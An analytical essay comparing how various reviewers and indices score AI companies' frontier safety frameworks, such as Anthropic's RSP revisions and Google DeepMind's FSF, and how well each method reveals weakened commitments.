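SaferAI thought risk tolerance mattered most, and wanted companies to express it as probability multiplied by severity. It described a conversation its staff had often had. One person says a model with ASL-3 safeguards is quite likely to cause more than a million deaths. The other puts the chance at about 5% and finds that acceptable, because they think the risk can't go much lower and inaction is at least as dangerous. The second person is therefore accepting more than 50,000 expected deaths (5% of a million). The two disagree partly about how much risk is tolerable, though they seem to be arguing only about safeguards. Stein-Perlman's "fine for now"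 verdicts also depend on how much risk he considers tolerable, which he didn't quantify.

SaferAI's first ratings didn't take RSP 2.0 into account, so it presumably cut the score later because of the revision and not because of a new method. But the total gives little idea of what got worse. If it was a plain average of the three dimensions, a fall of 0.9 in one would have lowered it as much as a fall of 0.3 in each.

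The rating also left out internal governance, because SaferAI worried about double-counting. In RSP 2.0, Anthropic loosened several safeguards and thresholds but added limits on non-disparagement clauses and an annual outside review of its procedures. The loosening could lower Anthropic's rating, but the additions probably did little or nothing to raise it because they concern governance.

### The clause verdicts

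A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* asked what others thought of criticism by "Henry from SaferAI", presumably Henry Papadatos, who later co-wrote SaferAI's 2025 assessment. He mainly objected that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and measures with descriptions and objectives, and was in effect asking people to trust it. The table compares this criticism and the clause-by-clause reply to it with Stein-Perlman's own views.

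| Subject | SaferAI's criticism | The reply | Stein-Perlman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research threshold | No longer a quantitative benchmark | Weaker, because much higher | Small concerns about measuring it |
| Weapons threshold | No separate verdict | Hardly weaker | No verdict |
| Deployment standard | Objectives instead of measures | Weaker, but not hugely | OK, but fails the LeCun test |
| Security standard | No separate verdict | No weaker, though both versions are vague | Too vague, a complaint he later dropped |
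| Text as a whole | Vaguer | Vaguer, but the old text wasn't precise either | No overall verdict |

The reply included one possible exception, on weapons. The new threshold concerns help to people with only a basic science background, so it might not cover a model that helped a moderately sophisticated group but not beginners.

SaferAI's example of lost precision is weaker than it looks. The example, which may be Papadatos's, contrasts the old 50% score for autonomous replication with the new threshold for AI research, which is a different ability. The old tasks were also only placeholders, and the new threshold does include a number, although no test of a model can measure it directly.

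Another critic on LessWrong made a similar mistake about RSP 2.0. He retracted part of his complaint after accepting that the old policy hadn't required Anthropic to specify its evaluations in advance either, but he still thought the old version was at least meant to set conditions that depended on the results of specific tests. This seems about right, because Anthropic moved away from an approach it had only partly carried out. The loss was real but smaller than a comparison with an idealised RSP 1.0 suggests.

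SaferAI and Stein-Perlman also disagree about how a policy should change as a company learns. SaferAI expected the RSP to become more specific with experience, while Stein-Perlman came to think that Anthropic shouldn't name particular security measures before anyone knew which would work best. That is a good argument about measures, but it applies less well to results, because a company can say how hard its safeguards must be to break without specifying its methods.

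### SaferAI's later assessment

SaferAI used a more elaborate method in its next assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI published a quotation, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score.

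A company gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 10% if it barely acknowledges it. The next steps are 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, each on different criteria, and two more checked it for consistency. Governance was now one of four equally weighted dimensions:

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
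|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |

Governance was Anthropic's best dimension. The other three averaged about 29%, so leaving governance out in 2024 could well have affected the rating.

The difference between 1.9 out of 5 (38%) in 2024 and 34% now doesn't show whether Anthropic's policy got weaker, because the two ratings measure different things. The 2024 rating drew on all of a company's public documents, including research papers. The new one covers only the frameworks, and it also assesses governance. Stelling and colleagues say they will keep the method fixed, which should make later comparisons more useful.

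A small edit can go unnoticed even when the scoring method is fixed. Suppose all 65 criteria had equal weight, and a company's score on one fell from 50% to 25% because it changed "we will" to "we may" in one clause. Its overall score would fall by 25 ÷ 65 ≈ 0.4 points, which might disappear in rounding, so someone would have to look at the individual scores to notice.

The method also tests whether a commitment exists more than how good it is, as its authors acknowledge. A company can score well for having a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time. Stein-Perlman would probably have criticised the company for setting it that high.

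SaferAI and Stein-Perlman clearly differ on some individual clauses. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for board oversight because a board committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them. Stein-Perlman read much the same provisions but expected OpenAI's leaders to do what they wanted. SaferAI gave Anthropic 75% for external review because the company promised roughly annual checks of whether it was following its procedures. In the comments on RSP 2.0, Stein-Perlman had written that procedural auditing "doesn't solve the object-level problem", which is whether the models are safe and the security is adequate.

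Stelling and colleagues largely agreed with Stein-Perlman about Google DeepMind. Both criticised its reliance on discretionary phrasing. Stelling and colleagues scored it one point below Meta, while AI Lab Watch's scorecard put it far ahead of Meta, but the scorecard also counted safety research and other conduct. Stein-Perlman's written reviews are therefore closer to SaferAI's method than his scores are.

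SaferAI has at least one conflict of interest, which it disclosed. It helped write the framework of G42, a company that came third with 24%. Readers can check the published reasoning, but should probably be more careful with G42's score than with the others.

SaferAI also looked at revisions, and found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. One example came from AI Lab Watch. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. A score based only on the final text would reflect the lack of thresholds, but not the fact that xAI had removed them.

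### A rubric for the White House commitments

The White House commitments are the clearest example of how a scoring rubric works, because their wording stayed fixed while researchers examined what companies had done. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the original wording to divide the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then scored 16 companies on each.

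For example, one promise was about research on the risks AI poses to society. Part of it became four questions: does the company empower its trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, take steps to advance privacy, and take steps to protect children? A company got 1 if its own public documents contained enough evidence and 0 if they didn't.

They collected each company's main documents, used an AI search tool to look for more, and then compiled the sources for every company and indicator. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and stopped at the end of 2024. When scorers disagreed, they made the criteria more specific.

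OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of them scored zero.

Wang and colleagues' scoring is much easier to repeat than a review by one person. Another team could take the same documents and questions, find the exact judgments it disagreed with, and recalculate the totals. Stein-Perlman's comment that companies had technically met most of these commitments, often weakly, is harder to check because he didn't publish a count with it. He might still have been right, since a company can keep a promise without publishing proof. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that companies may have good reasons to stay silent about security, so a zero for weight security could mean that a company protects its weights poorly or that it keeps its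 protections secret.

Yes-or-no questions also lose detail. One indicator covers all the risks that red-teaming should address, so scorers have to mark partial coverage as either yes or no. The bug bounty promise can be kept in two ways, and the rubric has a separate indicator for each, so a company that fully kept the promise in one way could apparently get only half the points.

The method becomes much less useful when a company rewrites its promise. Suppose a company promises tests every three months, and researchers ask, "Does it test every three months?" If the company changes the interval to six months, the researchers can keep the question and mark the company against a promise it no longer makes, or change the question and give it full marks again. Neither score shows that the promise changed. To show that, the researchers would have to score the old and new texts against the same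 independent standard, such as SaferAI's, and publish the two results together.

### METR's comparison between companies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares companies' policies to find what they have in common and doesn't score them. The edition that covers twelve companies uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's.

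This comparison helps show whether a clause is unusual. If eleven companies promised to consider pausing and one didn't, the exception would be obvious. But the comparison mainly shows one version of each policy, so a reader can't tell whether the twelfth company removed its promise last month or never made one.

A decline that affected every company would be even harder to see in METR's comparison. If all twelve companies made their testing rules equally vague, they would still have that element in common. Comparing each policy with its own earlier versions, as Stein-Perlman's reviews do, would show that all twelve had weakened. METR is also not quite an outside observer, because it introduced the idea of these policies.

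### RSP 3.0

RSP 3.0 came out after Stein-Perlman had stopped, so other people judged it. They mostly disagreed about what a commitment is for.

GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund compared the structure of Anthropic's old and new policies. They found that Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment but hadn't lowered its existing safeguards, and that it had added regular Risk Reports and a roadmap for its safety work. Writing for themselves and not for GovAI, they distinguished between two things people often mean by "weaker". Anthropic was now promising less about future models, but this didn't immediately reduce the protection on its current ones.

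Anthropic's announcement presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new version's lead author, speaking for himself, defended it in more detail in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments", but argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't following similar ones.

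The second part of this is too generous to the first version. RSP 1.0 had an exception only for extreme emergencies, and Anthropic added the broader one for competitors a year later. By RSP 3.0, it had an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

An outside review, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, focused more on trust. It described the change as abandoning many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. It considered how far Anthropic had broken promises and how far it had benefited from people believing them. It also named Holden Karnofsky as an advocate of the change and noted that he hadn't worked at Anthropic when the company made the original commitments.

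Comparing clauses can't settle this. Someone who joined or supported the company because of the old promise might reasonably feel misled, even if the new policy is wiser. But a broken promise doesn't prove that the new policy is more dangerous. If a pause by Anthropic would only have let less careful companies take the lead, keeping the promise might not have made anyone safer.

Anthropic also changed how it described the policy's purpose. In its report on Claude 3 Opus, it said the RSP was meant to keep risks to society "below acceptable levels". In RSP 3.0, it writes that it aims for the benefits of its models to exceed their costs from the perspective of the world at large. A model with very large benefits could meet the second standard but fail the first, because it poses a risk that would be unacceptable on its own. SaferAI would want Anthropic to state the probability and severity in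 either case.

### FSF 3.1 and the panel of July 2026

The newsletter Frontier Risk was more favorable to version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's safety policy. It judged the new version an overall improvement on the previous one, though it objected to the company's reliance on internal judgment. This verdict resembles Stein-Perlman's on OpenAI in 2025, since both reviewers considered whether the text had improved separately from whether it was good enough. Frontier Risk published its reasons, but the verdict is still one newsletter's judgment.

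The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had the widest scope. Its panel gave companies American-style letter grades in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing and public messaging. The panel found that four companies had weakened or removed commitments to pause.

The institute published its grading sheets, which include a section on safety frameworks, so readers can see the basis for its letter grades. It also used a 34-question survey of companies, with 16 questions about whistleblowing and 3 about internal deployments. A survey can reveal information that isn't in any public policy, though companies choose how to answer.

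Anthropic still received the highest overall grade and led in five of the six domains, less than five months after dropping its pause commitment. These results are compatible because the grades cover much more than pausing, and a company can weaken its policy and remain ahead of its competitors, especially if they weaken theirs too. The finding about four companies is therefore more useful than the ranking for tracking revisions.

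The institute isn't neutral about these changes. Its president, Max Tegmark, had already criticised OpenAI's clause on lowering safeguards in response to competitors. But anyone can check his and Stein-Perlman's reasons for disagreeing about that clause against the text, while someone who disagrees with a B- has to work out which of many pieces of evidence led to it.

| Method | What it compares | Judge | Published evidence | How well it shows a change in wording |
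|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch reviews | Old and new clauses, and the new policy with what the danger requires | Stein-Perlman | Quotations and reasons | Well, for the clauses he chose |
| Clause verdicts on RSP 2.0 | Four parts of the old and new policies | A commenter | Brief reasons | Fairly well, but with little detail |
| SaferAI's 2024 rating | Companies' risk management with a 0–5 standard | SaferAI | Method and assessments | Only through a change in the rating |
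| Stelling and colleagues | Twelve frameworks with 65 criteria | SaferAI researchers | Quotations and reasons for 780 scores | In individual scores, if they repeat the assessment |
| Wang and colleagues | Companies' public conduct with fixed promises | Academic researchers | Sources and 480 yes-or-no scores | Poorly |
| METR | Twelve companies' policies with each other | METR | Comparison of the policy texts | Poorly, within one edition |
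| GovAI on RSP 3.0 | Structure of the old and new policies | Two researchers | Written analysis | Well |
| Frontier Risk on FSF 3.1 | The new version with the previous one | The newsletter | Written analysis | Well |
| Future of Life Institute | Companies' conduct and policies in six domains | A panel | Grading sheets and a company survey | In specific findings, but not in the overall grade |
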